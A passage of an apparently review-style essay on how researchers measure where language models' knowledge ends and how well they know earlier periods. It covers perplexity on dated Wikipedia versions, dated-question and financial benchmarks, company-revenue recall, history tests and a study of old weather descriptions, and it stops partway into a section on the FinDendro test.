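Outsiders can locate the end of a model's knowledge by measuring how well it predicts text from different dates, or by asking it about events from each month. Both methods show that knowledge often thins out over several months rather than stopping on one date. The first method measures familiarity and the second measures accuracy, but neither measures how confident the model is.

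### Effective cutoffs from dated text

Web pages change over time, so a model learns from particular versions of them. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used this to date models' knowledge of Wikipedia. They collected about 5,000 of its most edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

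$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *w_i* is the *i*th of the text's *n* tokens. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The articles are the same in every month, so differences between topics can't produce the result.

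News articles rarely change after publication, so the researchers looked for the month when perplexity on them starts to rise. They used 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected.

The Wikipedia results were less consistent. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, all trained on a corpus called the Pile, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from around March 2020, the date of the copy in the Pile. But RedPajama had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

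To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling each article and matched each result to the closest monthly version of that article. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. A web crawl made in 2023 can contain copies of articles from as far back as 2016, many of them on other websites. Software for removing duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's training data ran to February 2023 and excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

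Removing duplicates can make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier and less distinct minimum, because older copies from the web then carried more weight. Adding recent text therefore may not make a model's knowledge current if old versions of the same text greatly outnumber it.

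Perplexity shows which version of an article a model predicts best, but the model could still answer a question from a different version. Heavily edited articles may also have more old copies online than obscure ones. The explanation also depends on access to the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone notes that the team also tried the method on closed models but couldn't verify those findings.

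### Effective cutoffs from dated questions

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news stories, and the researchers kept those whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out. For instance, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

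The researchers put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find changepoints, the dates when the average score shifts abruptly. PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimise:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment}_j)+\beta m$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of changepoints, and *C* measures how poorly a single average describes the scores in a segment, typically as the sum of squared differences from that average. Each changepoint adds a fixed penalty, β, so the algorithm includes one only if it improves the fit by more than β. The researchers don't have to choose the number of drops in advance.

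Of the 35 models, 22 had more than one changepoint, 12 had one, and one weak model had none. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's published cutoff is January 2025, close to the second drop but nearly two years after the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops may correspond to different stages of training.

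The dates cast some doubt on this explanation. In 12 of the 22 models, the first drop fell between 29 January and 26 February 2023, and those 12 models came from nine developers. Nine developers probably did not all end a stage of training in the same few weeks. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on similar web data that became thinner. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had no drop at that time, so if the questions did become harder, they must have affected some models much more than others.

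Drops that are close together could also come from a gradual decline. PELT treats the average as constant within each segment, so it represents a slope as a series of steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash has changepoints in March and June 2024, which may reflect a single decline lasting a few months.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. The prompt instructed models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer, and post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its pretraining covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions in its first segment, 47% in its second and 95% in its third, so its falling scores could reflect missing knowledge, greater reluctance to answer, or both. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions after its changepoint in September 2023, ten months before its reported cutoff. Its average score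 still fell from 0.72 to 0.19, so it must have given many wrong answers.

### A monthly test of financial knowledge

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) dealt with refusals in *FinCutBench* by requiring an answer to every question in their main test. The test has 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets, and half are in English about US markets. The questions are divided equally among four kinds of fact: the economy and public policy, industries and supply chains, the path of whole markets, and the movements of individual assets.

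Li and colleagues ask, for example, on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close and how much US consumer prices rose in the year to July 2024. They assign each question to the month when the answer became public, so the July inflation figure counts as an August fact. They also require that the answer be hard to infer from earlier information. Three experts reviewed 126 of the questions that a language model had written from research reports, and at least two approved each one.

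Each model answered every question three times without search. The researchers first tested whether its accuracy in the earlier months was higher than both the 25% expected from guessing and its accuracy in the later months. If so, they fitted a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}(t)=a_{\mathrm{low}}+(a_{\mathrm{high}}-a_{\mathrm{low}})\left[\frac{B-t}{B-S}\right]_0^1$$

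*S* is the last month of the high plateau, and *B*, which Li and colleagues call the boundary, is the first month of the low one. The brackets limit the fraction to between 0 and 1. The researchers tried every allowed pair of months and kept the pair with the smallest squared error. They checked that the dates barely moved when they required a longer low plateau, then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions.

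Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline in October 2025 and had reached its low level by June 2026, the date Anthropic gives for both the model's reliable knowledge and its training data. According to the fitted curve, accuracy had fallen halfway from the upper plateau to the lower one by February and three-quarters of the way by April.

The evidence that its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined much faster is weak. That model's score fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, but with 200 questions a month, this fall is only about twice its standard error, and the score was never far above guessing. The resampled boundaries also ranged widely, from July 2024 to April 2025.

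A model with little knowledge may show no boundary. Li and colleagues detected no decline in accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, across questions covering more than three years. A model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose, so its knowledge could still end without a detectable decline. The low plateau can also be above 25%, so a model may still know some facts from after its boundary.

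### Measured boundaries and published dates

The table compares Li and colleagues' boundaries with the dates developers publish. The last column gives the middle 90% of the resampled boundaries, excluding samples in which the method found no boundary.

| Model | Published knowledge date | Measured boundary | Range when resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
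| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None found | June 2026 | June–July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 | February–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

Three of the boundaries fall in the same month as Anthropic's published reliable date. That date is meant to be the last month of extensive knowledge, while the boundary is the first month in which accuracy has reached its low level. If both fall in June, accuracy is already low that month, so the published date is later than the test results support.

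OpenAI's published dates are more conservative. GPT-6 Astra's boundary is two months after its published date, and nearly all the resampled boundaries fall in June. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of Astra's training data, so it isn't surprising that the model knows facts from after April. GPT-5.6 Sol's boundary is four months after its published date, but only a third of its resampled boundaries fall in June, and the gap could be as short as one month. Sol's fitted decline began in November 2025, so its published date falls partway down the slope, when the model still had about 57% of its earlier advantage over the low plateau.

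Other tests have found that knowledge ends earlier than developers report. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models only a date, asked 20 times what the market then did, and calculated a recall rate for each month. The effective cutoff was the last month with a recall rate above 0.1. Jia reported a cutoff only for models whose recalled market directions were right more often than chance. Three small models failed this check. They guessed in every month, so without the check they would have seemed to have no cutoff.

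The 12 remaining models had effective cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of them also had official cutoffs. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of these models, the same for one, and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's effective cutoff, for example, was June 2025, six months before its official one.

Jia's test put Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024, four months before Anthropic's date of February 2025. That result is within the range that Li and colleagues found when they resampled their questions, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree. Some difference would be expected anyway, because a model should be able to recognise the right option among four for later dates than it can recall a market's direction from the date alone. Moving the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2 shifted the cutoff by no more than a month for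 nine of the 12 models, but by as much as nine months for Kimi-K2.6.

### Different facts have different cutoffs

Li and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each kind of fact. All dates below are in 2026. An asterisk means that one of the fits reached the latest month the method allows, so the true boundary could be later.

| Model | Economy and policy | Industries and supply chains | Whole markets | Individual assets |
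|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | July* | June | May | June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June* | March | April | June* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | August* | July* | April | Unclear |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | August* | June | March | No decline found |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March | No decline found | No decline found | No decline found |
| Qwen3.8-27B | March | No decline found | No decline found | No decline found |

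In the first four models, knowledge of the economy and public policy lasted two to five months longer than knowledge of market paths. This is probably because many articles repeat an inflation figure or an interest-rate decision, while few mention the day an index had its lowest close. These differences may also explain part of Claude Haiku 5.5's gradual decline, since the overall average falls slowly if accuracy falls quickly but in different months for different kinds of fact. The cases where no decline was found are less informative, because they rest on only 50 questions a month and the model may have known few such facts to begin with.

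Results also varied by language and market. Sol was ten percentage points more accurate on the English questions about US markets than on the Chinese questions about Chinese markets, but its boundary for the English questions was March, three months earlier than for the Chinese ones. More knowledge of a subject therefore doesn't always mean more recent knowledge. The test can't separate the effects of language and market because each language was paired with only one market.

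A boundary based on all the questions may not apply to a particular task. Li and colleagues asked models to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies, and counted an answer as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. Sol's success rate was 87% for results published in the six months before its decline began and 31% for results published after its boundary. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate fell only from 40% to 30%. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that could not have known any of the answers, fell by almost as much on the same questions, from 14% to 4%. The test therefore provides no clear evidence that Haiku 5.5 knew more about results from before its decline, though the uncertainty is about 18 points either way.

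### Why accuracy falls before the cutoff

Researchers noticed a dip in accuracy on recent facts well before these monthly tests. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) tested models on TempLAMA, a set of questions about facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. The models' accuracy peaked on facts from 2015 or 2017 and then fell towards 2020, although the training data ran to June 2021 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and later for the others.

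Wallat and colleagues suggest a cause they call temporal inertia, in which older answers remain more common in the training text after a fact has changed. When asked which team Tom Brady played for in 2020, one model answered the New England Patriots, his team for the previous 20 years, instead of the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. The researchers estimate that the three models they examined missed the latest change in 9% to 19% of cases. Many errors occurred simply because a model gave the same answer whatever year the question specified, which happened for 21% to 67% of the changing facts. If that answer is an old one, accuracy will be lower for later years even if the model was trained on plenty of recent text.

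Accuracy also falls for facts that stay the same, so changed answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), Herel, Bartek and colleagues tested models on more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024. They put different dates in front of each event's headline and counted the date that made the whole sentence most probable as the model's answer. On average, models identified the right year less often for recent events, which the researchers attribute to scarcer and less settled coverage.

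This method may exaggerate the dip, since the sentence's probability includes the probability of the date. If a year appears less often in the training text, that lowers the sentence's probability even when the model has learned about the event. Most of the models' data also ended around December 2023, so the 2024 results mainly cover events after the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* and *FinCutBench* avoid the problem with date probabilities and mostly ask about facts that don't change, and they still find declines. Outdated answers may deepen the dip, but it can occur without them.

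Harder questions are another possible cause. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models that came out before any of the months in the comparison. These models could only guess or reason from older knowledge, so a fall in their accuracy would mean the later questions were harder to guess. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first four and last four months of each newer model's initial test window, which lasted 12 or 13 months.

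| Model | Fall in the older models | Its own fall | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.9 | 50.2 | 46.3 (42.2 to 50.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3 | 46.8 | 43.5 (39.2 to 47.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.5 | 34.8 | 30.3 (26.1 to 34.4) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.7 | 13.9 | 10.2 (6.3 to 14.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 10.1 | 6.2 (2.0 to 10.5) |

The later questions seem slightly harder to guess, which accounts for little of the fall in the GPT models but more than a third of the fall in Gemini 3.8 Flash. This comparison covers the whole fall, including months after the cutoff, and leaves out Claude Haiku 5.5. Testing older models can't show whether the later facts are more obscure, because those models have no knowledge of even the famous ones.

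The remaining explanation, that the training data mentions later facts less often, fits the evidence best. It would explain why accuracy declines gradually, and why knowledge of widely reported economic figures seems to extend closer to the cutoff than knowledge of market paths. It is also consistent with the search of OLMo-2's training data for Federal Reserve documents, where the last match came a year before the model's reported cutoff. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has counted the training text behind these recent models month by month. A stronger test would be to put *FinCutBench*'s questions to a model with public training data and compare its accuracy on each fact with the number of times that fact appears in the data.

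### What one published date can tell a user

A model's published cutoff date shows only roughly where its knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* places the boundaries zero to four months after the published dates, while *HindsightBench* places them anywhere from eight months before to one month after. A model is therefore likely to know less about an event a few weeks before its published date than about similar events a year or two earlier.

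No fixed safety margin works for every model. Sol's decline began three months before its published cutoff date, and Claude Haiku 5.5's eight months before. If Claude Sonnet 4's first drop in *LLMLagBench* reflects a real loss of knowledge, even a one-year margin would be too short. The published date also doesn't indicate how accurate the model was before its decline. In January 2025, just before its measured boundary, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 12 percentage points above guessing on the financial questions.

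A published cutoff date also doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events. A researcher testing Sol's ability to forecast might use events from March 2026, after its published cutoff, and end up testing its memory instead. For forecasting tests, a published date that is too early is a bigger problem than one that is too late.

A single date also doesn't show differences between subjects. Google gives March 2026 as Gemini 3.8 Flash's general knowledge date, but says that in some domains its knowledge extends only to January 2025, 14 months earlier.

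## Tests of knowledge of the more distant past

Models also know less about earlier decades than about recent ones, at least when researchers ask the same question about every year. Tests that span centuries are harder to interpret because a question about the Stone Age can be easier than one about 1900. Most history tests also record only whether an answer was right, not how confident the model was.

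### Company revenues since 1980

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges. Their 197,011 questions cover 1980 to 2022 and differ only in the company and the year. Four models answered the full set. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups: a number within 10% of the true revenue, a number outside that range, and no number.

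Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 6.32% of companies in 1995 and 54.17% in 2017. US companies' filings have been freely available online since 1995, so the figures for both years were public. But a model is much less likely to learn a figure that appears in one filing than one that news stories and reference pages repeat.

The mix of companies changes from year to year as some go bankrupt and others join the stock market. To check that this didn't explain the trend, Shah and colleagues looked separately at 430 companies with figures for all 43 years, and accuracy was again higher for later years. GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also more accurate for later years, on a smaller set of 200 questions per year. In a side test on Spanish football, Llama-3-70B recalled teams' points totals better for recent seasons than for earlier ones.

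The rise stops just before the end, with all the models doing worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Shah and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that text thins out before the cutoff, as the monthly tests found. The 10% tolerance may also contribute, because it lets a model pass by giving the figure for a neighbouring year. Apple's revenue was $265.6 billion in 2018, $260.2 billion in 2019 and $274.5 billion in 2020, so the previous year's figure would count as right for both 2019 and 2020. In 2021 revenue jumped to $365.8 billion, so the 2020 figure would be 25% too low. If many companies had similar jumps, accuracy would fall even if the models had seen as much text about 2021 as about 2020.

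Nobody counted the training text behind these answers, but company size is a rough substitute because people write more about large companies. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for each year, so it compares large and small companies within the same year. The table shows their coefficients converted into the factor by which the odds change for a tenfold increase in a company's market value.

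| Model | Odds of a right number | Odds of a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |

If Llama-3-70B had a 20% chance of giving one company's revenue correctly, it would have about a 41% chance for a company ten times as large. Similarly, in the football test, the odds of a right answer were about 23 times as high for Spain's first division as for its second, with the season and finishing position held fixed. A model's knowledge of a single year can therefore be much thinner on some subjects than on others.

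### What a refusal to answer reveals

The company study is unusual among tests of older knowledge because it records when models declined to give a number. Its "hallucination rate", however, is easy to misread. It is the share of failures in which the model gave a number:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}}+n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}+n_{\text{none}}}$$

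Shah and colleagues found that this rate is higher in the years models know best, and describe the pattern as overconfidence. But a higher rate doesn't mean a number from those years is less reliable. The example below uses success rates close to Llama-3-70B's for 1995 and 2017, with invented figures for the other outcomes.

| Outcome for 1,000 questions | Thin year | Dense year |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 60 | 540 |
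| Wrong number | 280 | 370 |
| No number | 660 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 80% |
| Share of all numbers given that are right | 18% | 59% |

In this example, the model's hallucination rate is much higher for the dense year, but the numbers it gives for that year are more than three times as likely to be right. It gives a number for 34% of the questions about the thin year and 91% of those about the dense year. A model should behave this way if it has some sense of which years it knows less about.

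The model is more willing to answer questions about dense years than thin ones, but within a dense year its willingness is a poor guide to which facts it knows. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it declines 70% in the thin year but only 20% in the dense one. A user who treats any number as a sign of knowledge would be wrong about 370 companies. The regression on company size also supports this finding, because models gave both more right numbers and more wrong numbers for large companies than for small ones.

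A model that declined to answer might have given the right number if pressed, so the study can't show how often models declined to give revenues they knew. Some wrong numbers for dense years may be near misses, although the trend in GPT-4o's results was similar with tolerances of 5% and 20%. Token probabilities might separate right revenues from wrong ones much better than refusals do, but the researchers didn't report them.

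Newer models may also be more selective about when they decline to answer. GPT-4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-4o but gave fewer wrong numbers for the most recent years. All these models are old by current standards.

### Why early history can look easy

A much longer test seems to show the opposite trend. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used about 36,000 data points on some 600 past societies from the Seshat Global History Databank, which historians and research assistants have built since 2011. Each question names a society, a span of years and a characteristic, such as writing or professional military officers. The model must classify the characteristic as present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The "inferred" options are for cases where direct evidence is sparse but indirect evidence suggests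 an answer.

Almost half the right answers are "present", so the main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right responses across the four possible answers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{present}}+r_{\text{absent}}+r_{\text{inferred present}}+r_{\text{inferred absent}}\right)$$

Here *r* is the model's accuracy on questions with that answer. Guessing scores 25%. The seven models scored from 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46% (GPT-4-Turbo). Scores were generally higher for earlier periods, as the selected periods below show.

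| Period | Questions | GPT-4-Turbo | Mean of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–8000 BCE | 34 | 42.9% | 36.1% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 55.3% | 45.1% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 53.5% | 45.0% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 2,499 | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| 0–500 CE | 3,570 | 45.5% | 40.4% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 7,343 | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 38.7% | 35.7% |

Far more text exists about the world since 1500 than about the Neolithic, so these results seem to contradict the idea that models are more accurate about periods with more text. The most likely reason is that many of the early questions can be answered without any text about the society. One worked example in the prompts is whether fiction existed in a "Pre-Ceramic" society between 7800 and 7200 BCE. The answer given is "absent", and the explanation mentions only that the urban revolution came thousands of years later. A model can get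 this right from the rough date when writing began, even if its training data included nothing about that society. By 1500 CE, writing, coinage and gunpowder all existed, so the date alone rules out much less.

A larger share of "absent" answers in early periods wouldn't by itself raise the score, because a model that always answers "absent" gets 25% balanced accuracy however common that answer is. Absences that are easy to work out would raise it. A model that could tell present from absent perfectly but never chose an "inferred" option would score 50%, which is above every model's overall result and not far below GPT-4-Turbo's best period. Scores like those for the Neolithic are therefore possible with little detailed knowledge.

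The coding rules add noise to the scores. Another worked example concerns specialised government buildings in south-western Iran between 5100 and 4700 BCE. Its explanation is also that such things came later, but here the answer is "inferred absent". A model could understand both cases and still lose a point because it didn't know which label Seshat's researchers had chosen. The published prompts also match the four letters to the options differently in the general instructions and in the questions. But the labels can't explain the low scores in general, because GPT-4-Turbo scored 60% when the only options were "present" and "absent", where guessing gives 50%.

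Regional differences explain little of the trend. The seven models averaged 35.5% on Oceania and 36.5% on sub-Saharan Africa, against 42.1% on Latin America, and the early periods contain few questions about Oceania. But the two low-scoring regions supply only 2,559 questions. Even if all of them fell after 1500, they would lower that period's average by only about two points. The average drops by more than nine points between 8000–6000 BCE and the period after 1500. Hauser and colleagues also point to the Basin of Mexico, where GPT-4-Turbo did better on earlier years even though the number of questions stayed roughly the same between 5000 and 1000 BCE.

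The regional scores suggest that accuracy is an unreliable measure of how much text there is about a region. The models averaged 38.9% on Europe, lower than on Latin America, though there is surely more text about European history. Questions about Europe may be harder.

The highest scores also rest on few questions. Only 1,614, about 4% of the total, concern the time before 3000 BCE. In the earliest period, three of the seven models scored exactly 33.3%, the score a model would get by repeating one answer if only three of the four answer options were ever correct. This suggests that guessing would score 33% in that period, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. The drop after 1500 is much better supported because it rests on thousands of questions.

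The results therefore neither refute nor support the density account. Whether a period is thin depends on the questions people ask, and Hauser and colleagues asked questions about the Neolithic that a model can answer from less text. A fairer comparison would drop every question whose answer follows from general chronology and then recalculate the scores. This is possible because Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* releases each model's answer to each question. By its simpler measure, the share of right answers, the best model scores 53%, only slightly above the roughly 47% that always answering "present" would score. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B score below that baseline.

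It is unclear whether newer models show the same pattern. Hauser said in Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* that the team looked forward to testing models such as o3, but Stanford AIMS Lab's release lists only the original seven models, all from 2024 or earlier.

### The same centuries with different coverage

Comparing subjects from the same centuries can avoid the problem of easy questions about early periods. One such comparison is between the Song dynasty, which ruled much of China from 960 to 1279, and the Liao and then the Jin, which ruled the north for much of that time and left far fewer records.

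In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about the imperial examination, which selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years, and 10,891 criteria for scoring the answers. A model earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for faults such as invented sources. Its score is the net total as a percentage of the points available. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers, and its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with those of historians.

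The best of the 18 models scored above 30 on some of the well-documented dynasties, the Tang, Song and Ming. Scores were often much lower on the Liao and Jin. Since the Liao and Jin overlapped with the Song, their age can't explain the difference. This difference fits the density account better than any result from HiST-LLM. However, Gao and colleagues didn't count training text, and each dynasty has only a modest number of questions.

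Historians averaged 29.33 when they worked from memory and scored 60.67 with reference works, while the best models reached about 34. A low score on specialist history is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is unusually thin, because experts working from memory also miss most of these questions.

In an earlier French test, *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage (LLM)*, Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues (2024) asked ten chatbots 62 questions about the history of Poitou, in western France. Accuracy differed little between events up to nine centuries apart. It was 36% for the battle of Poitiers in 732, 41% for the battle there in 1356, 38% for the religious war of 1568–70 and 37% for the siege of La Rochelle in 1627–28. But it was only 18% for crafts in early modern Poitou, a subject from the same centuries as the war and the siege.

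Chartier and colleagues attribute the gap to crafts being a vague subject. Scarcer text may also explain it, and the study can't separate the two reasons because questions about crafts also asked for different kinds of answer. Question type had a large effect, with only 9% of answers fully right when the question asked for a list.

These chatbots rarely declined to answer, even though only about a third of their answers were fully right. They failed to give an answer about 5% of the time, and that figure includes technical faults. One question was how many battles took place in the "wars of Rohan", a name for the Huguenot rebellions of the 1620s, which the Duke of Rohan led. Every chatbot except Google's Bard brought up Middle-earth, where Tolkien placed a kingdom called Rohan. When a model has little training data on a subject, it may answer about a more familiar one with the same name,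 without sounding unsure. The models were early, several were small, and some struggled with French, so the error rates are out of date.

### A school exam where recent history is harder

Newer models do far better on school-level history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 96%, while the average human candidate scored 44%.

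Nearly all the models did very well on antiquity. They differed most on the twentieth century, particularly on Poland under communism. Six of the eight models also did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 points, while the top two had almost no gap. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history.

As in HiST-LLM, the older period was easier, probably largely because of the questions. A Polish school exam covers the outlines of ancient history, which textbooks everywhere repeat, but tests the details of Poland's recent past. There is plenty of text about communist Poland, though much of it is in Polish, and it may still contain too little to answer questions as detailed as which propaganda campaign a poster belonged to.

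Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the ability to reason within a historical period more than they lacked facts. On some of the hardest questions, models recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order, or identified the right people but placed them in the wrong period. Most questions also came with documents, images or tables, so the exam tested reading as well as recall. The 112 short-answer questions were spread over six periods, so the measured differences between periods are rough.

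Each model answered every exam question three times, which gives an indirect hint about confidence. Six of the eight models failed all three times to identify which of two passages from a chronicle described later events, so agreement between repeated answers would probably have given little warning of these errors. The researchers didn't measure confidence by period, so the exam can't show whether the models were less sure about communist Poland than about Rome.

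### Do models fill old periods with the present?

A model with little text about a period might fall back on what is true today. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, report a possible example. They gave six models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and written between 1500 and 2000, and asked them to score the temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to local conditions at the time. They subtracted the score climate historians had assigned from the model's score, so a positive difference means the model's estimate was too warm.

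| Date of quotation | Mean error of the six models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.48 | −0.68 to −0.30 |
| 1600–1699 | −0.55 | −0.78 to −0.28 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.48 to −0.02 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.31 | −0.02 to +0.46 |
| 1850–1899 | +0.31 | −0.01 to +0.60 |
| 1900–1949 | +0.62 | +0.20 to +1.01 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.20 | −0.52 to +0.81 |

Errors became warmer with time in every model, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Creanga and Dinu interpret this as a present-day assumption overriding the text. They support this with a second test of four of the models, in which removing explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations barely changed the trend.

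All six models' estimates were too cold in every century before 1800, which is a problem for this interpretation. If models assumed today's warmth for periods with little text, their estimates should be too warm for the oldest quotations, where text is scarcest. The models may have learned that Europe was colder before 1800 and applied this to a scale that already measures each month against its own era. Removing the dates doesn't rule this out, because archaic spelling and vocabulary still reveal roughly how old a text is. The style of the sources may also have changed, for example if early chroniclers described ordinary frosts more dramatically.

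An uneven sample can't explain the whole trend. The quotations from before 1900 had equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months in each period, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error still rose from −0.33 in the sixteenth century to +0.60 in the late nineteenth. But the year accounts for only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors.

More importantly, the models were given the quotations, so the study tests how they interpret old text rather than what they remember about old weather. It also doesn't measure their confidence. The results are a good reason to distrust comparisons between centuries that rely on a model's readings, but they don't show that models fill gaps in their knowledge of a period with present-day assumptions.

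### Missing text and missing evidence

A model may be unable to answer a question about the past because the answer is rare in its training text, or because nobody knows the answer. Databases list the 1985 revenues of thousands of US companies, so a model that doesn't know one of these figures should say so, and the user can look it up. If no record survives of how many people lived in a ninth-century town, the model should say that nobody knows.

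The amount of text about a subject doesn't always match the strength of the evidence. Historians have written a great deal about the Roman Empire, but Hauser and colleagues note that historians' estimates of its peak population range from 50 million to more than 150 million. A model trained on dozens of books about the empire should still have low confidence in any one figure. Conversely, a well-kept town archive can hold good evidence that the model was never trained on because nobody has digitised it.

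A model can learn from books about Rome that the city's population figures are uncertain, but its training text contains no such warning about the contents of an undigitised archive. The model may therefore sound suitably cautious about famous historical uncertainties but be overconfident about local facts it has never read.

The existing tests provide little evidence of what models do when evidence is missing, because most of their questions are about things that scholars can establish. Shah and colleagues used only companies whose revenue is known. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently. Seshat records what is unknown or disputed, but HiST-LLM includes only the four definite or inferred answers, and its prompt instructs models to answer even if they are unsure.

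This selection matters most for periods with few surviving sources. Users can ask about a ninth-century kingdom's prices, harvests or village officials even if nobody recorded them, while a test contains only the few facts that were recorded. A model could therefore be well calibrated on the test but far too confident on users' questions.

HiST-LLM's "inferred" options come closest to testing whether a model can judge how good the evidence is. GPT-4o chose both "inferred present" and "inferred absent" much more often than Seshat's researchers did. It may have been too cautious or had trouble telling direct evidence from indirect. Testing whether models can recognise missing evidence would require questions whose correct answer is that no evidence survives, mixed with equally obscure questions that historians can answer.

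## What models say they know about each period

A direct test of whether a model's confidence falls where its accuracy does needs both an answer and a claim about knowing it, for the same dated facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, collected both for US economic facts from 1999 to 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the same quarter in which its knowledge ended. For earlier facts, though, it often chose "I do not know" while also giving the right value. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, kept claiming knowledge after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

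### How FinDendro pairs answers with claims

Qian and colleagues built their test, FinDendro, for people who try out forecasting methods on past data. Some of these people rely on what a model says it knows to check that it doesn't already remember the outcome.

The test has 2,226 facts. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures, such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 are month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 are monthly records of whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its target interest rate. The right answer is the value published at the time, even if a statistics office revised it later.

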